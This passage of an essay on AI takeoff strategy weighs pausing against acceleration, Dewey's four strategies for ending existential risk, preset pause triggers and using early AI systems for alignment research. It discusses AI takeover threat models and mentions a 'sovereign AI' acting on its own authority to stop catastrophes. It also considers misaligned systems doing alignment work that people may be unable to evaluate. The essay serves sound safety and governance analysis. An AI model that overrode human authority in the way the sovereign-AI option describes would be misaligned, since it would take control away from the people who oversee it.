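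The same reasoning supports pausing later, when good AI assistants exist. A commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes used to think slowing down was pointless, and still thinks a year's pause at the time of GPT-2 would have changed nothing. But he now thinks six extra months might decide the outcome, because he has seen agents greatly speed up the best alignment researchers he knows. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict when AI will become dangerous, so waiting for the ideal moment could mean missing it.

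A reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, since takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies can choose only whether to accelerate. The reader imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, a fast takeoff is possible and alignment is hard, and acceleration lowers the chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the other, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, and acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. Averaged across both worlds, the chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it.

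That example depends on acceleration helping in the second world. If acceleration lowered survival there from 5% to 4%, it would be the wrong choice in both worlds. Forethought expects early takeoffs to be faster, which is a reason to doubt that acceleration helps. But Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also lists starting an intelligence explosion earlier as one way to make it last longer, since faster algorithmic progress now leaves less to discover later.

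The case for starting early was more plausible a few years ago. The companies have started early, their models have improved fairly steadily, and researchers now have capable systems to study, which fits the argument. But the coordination that was supposed to be easier hasn't produced a slowdown, and AI has begun to take over research while there may still be much software progress left to make. Accelerating further would use up the remaining months before anyone knew whether the takeoff would be fast.

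### Dewey's four ways to end the danger

So far the arithmetic has treated the takeoff as a single event. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, points out that the danger may recur with every new project. If each project has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that all go well falls below half at the fourteenth project. If the chance is 1%, it falls below half at the sixty-ninth. Making each project safer postpones the catastrophe, but people are secure only once the period of risk ends.

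Dewey found four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end it:

- **International coordination**, in which governments together keep anyone from running a dangerous project. MIRI's draft is an example.
- **A sovereign AI**, which acts on its own authority to prevent catastrophes.
- **An AI-empowered project**, whose members use their AI to stop dangerous projects elsewhere.
- **Some other decisive technological advantage** that allows its owner to do the same without advanced AI.

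He adds that a strategy has to work even if governments take over or restrict projects, and even if some projects can't or won't devote resources to safety. It can't assume, for example, that everyone will adopt a safe method as soon as someone publishes it.

The last three strategies require somebody to hold enough power to overrule the rest of the world, which is what makes a fast takeoff frightening. They also depend on solving alignment or finding some other extraordinary technology. International coordination avoids this, but it has to last. If a treaty has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it is more likely than not to collapse within 23 years.

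*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* concludes that cooperative development is the best national policy if timelines are long and alignment is fairly easy. Seeking a strategic advantage becomes more viable if timelines are short or alignment is moderately difficult, particularly when cooperation looks unlikely. So people who expect a takeoff soon have more reason to favour a race for the lead, although a race is likely to make the takeoff faster.

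### Work to do in advance

In an earlier set of slides, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, Dewey (2014) judged that planning and carrying out a complete solution was probably too hard, because people knew too little about the AI that would arrive. He proposed instead to improve the position of whoever has to deal with it. Those people will need to understand the risks, be able to coordinate, and have the technical knowledge.

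He listed questions that researchers could start on at once: which resources limit self-improvement, how reliably anyone could predict an explosion or contain one in its early stages, and whether it is possible to build systems that resist exploding. Researchers have made good progress on the first question, with estimates of r and the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues worked out for a self-sustaining loop. A regulator could use these results to decide when to worry.

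Dewey took as his example climate science, where part-time academic work and very simple early models turned out to matter for a long time. He also noted that the process might take tens or hundreds of years, which is a serious drawback if the takeoff is near.

Forethought also wants people to prepare for the problems besides misaligned AI that an intelligence explosion would bring. It thinks people can't leave all of these problems to a future superintelligence, because they will have to make some decisions before they have one they can trust. Critics reply that none of this preparation matters if AI takes over.

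In the running example, people avoid catastrophe in 62 of 100 futures, 6 with a fast takeoff and 56 with a gradual one. Preparing for new weapons or for the rights of digital beings helps only in those 62, and so helps about nine times as often after a gradual takeoff as after a fast one. But if takeoff is gradual, much of this work could wait until takeoff begins. Working on these problems now makes most sense where waiting would be fatal, for instance on rules about who may give orders to the first very powerful AI.

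### Preset triggers

A takeoff of a few months leaves no time to argue about whether a warning is real. One answer is to decide beforehand how to respond. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, pause if a model fails, and resume only once they meet certain safety thresholds. It describes four versions: developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, they could sign an agreement, they could share a single auditor and all pause if any one model failed, or the law could require both the tests and the pause.

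The version with a shared auditor best addresses the companies' fear of falling behind, because they all stop together. It would also frustrate them, since each could lose months because of a competitor's bad result. The legal version is the hardest to abandon, but legislators have to pass the law first.

Triggers work less well the faster AI improves. Suppose it takes six weeks to run the tests, confirm the result and stop. If software efficiency doubles every nine months, it improves by about 12% in that time. If it doubles every month, it improves by a factor of almost three, and by the time the developers pause, they have a different system from the one that failed. A trigger for a fast takeoff therefore has to go off well before the danger, when the company will be tempted to say that nothing is wrong.

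### Using early AI systems for alignment research

Much present planning relies on the hope that AI will do the alignment work. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* gives the usual reasons: building an AI that helps with alignment may be much easier than solving alignment, evaluating such research is easier than doing it, and fairly narrow AI may be enough. Each generation of models would help align the next, so the assistants would never have to be more advanced than the systems they work on.

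Scher and colleagues consider this an irresponsible gamble, but accept that it might work if companies were much more careful than they are now. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones are more likely to be dangerous. The plan also requires those systems to be aligned already, or to do useful work despite being misaligned. A reader of the *Short timelines* post objected that people can judge alignment research only while they understand it at least as well as the AI does.

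In a fast takeoff, the plan also has to start at the right moment. A company would have to turn most of its AI labour over to safety just when that labour had become most valuable for getting ahead. It could prepare now, using few resources, by deciding what share of its chips would go to alignment research during the takeoff and by collecting problems with answers that people can check.

### When the two aims conflict

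The benefits of prevention and preparation partly overlap. In the running example, halving p saves 9 points, and so does lowering f from 0.8 to 0.5. Doing both saves 13.5 points rather than 18, because preparation makes a fast takeoff less important to prevent, and prevention makes the preparation less likely to be needed. This is only a mild reason to specialise, since nobody knows which effort will succeed.

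Preventing a fast takeoff and preparing to survive one conflict more seriously over automated research. MIRI wants a halt before anyone builds AI that can do AI research. But much the same systems could do alignment research, so a successful halt would take away the main tool in most companies' plans. Someone who thinks AI will solve alignment should want the halt to come later or to exempt safety work. An exemption would be hard to police, because a method that makes an AI more reliable often makes it more capable too.

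The two goals also conflict over whether a country should seek a lead in AI. Forethought suggests that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down through the most dangerous period and keep its rivals cooperative by credibly promising them a share of the benefits. Such a lead would help the country survive a fast takeoff. But rivals have no way to tell whether a country seeking a lead plans to slow down or to press its advantage, so the effort to gain one could start the race that causes a fast takeoff.

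Other work serves both aims. Inspectors who can tell what a data centre is doing could enforce a limit on automated research and give the first warning that a takeoff had begun. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", wants to begin with more openness about how companies use their models internally. This would show regulators how much research AI is doing and show safety researchers which systems they need to test. Better alignment methods would also make a halt easier to agree to, because governments could see what would have to happen before it ended. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for ending it should be that researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over several years.
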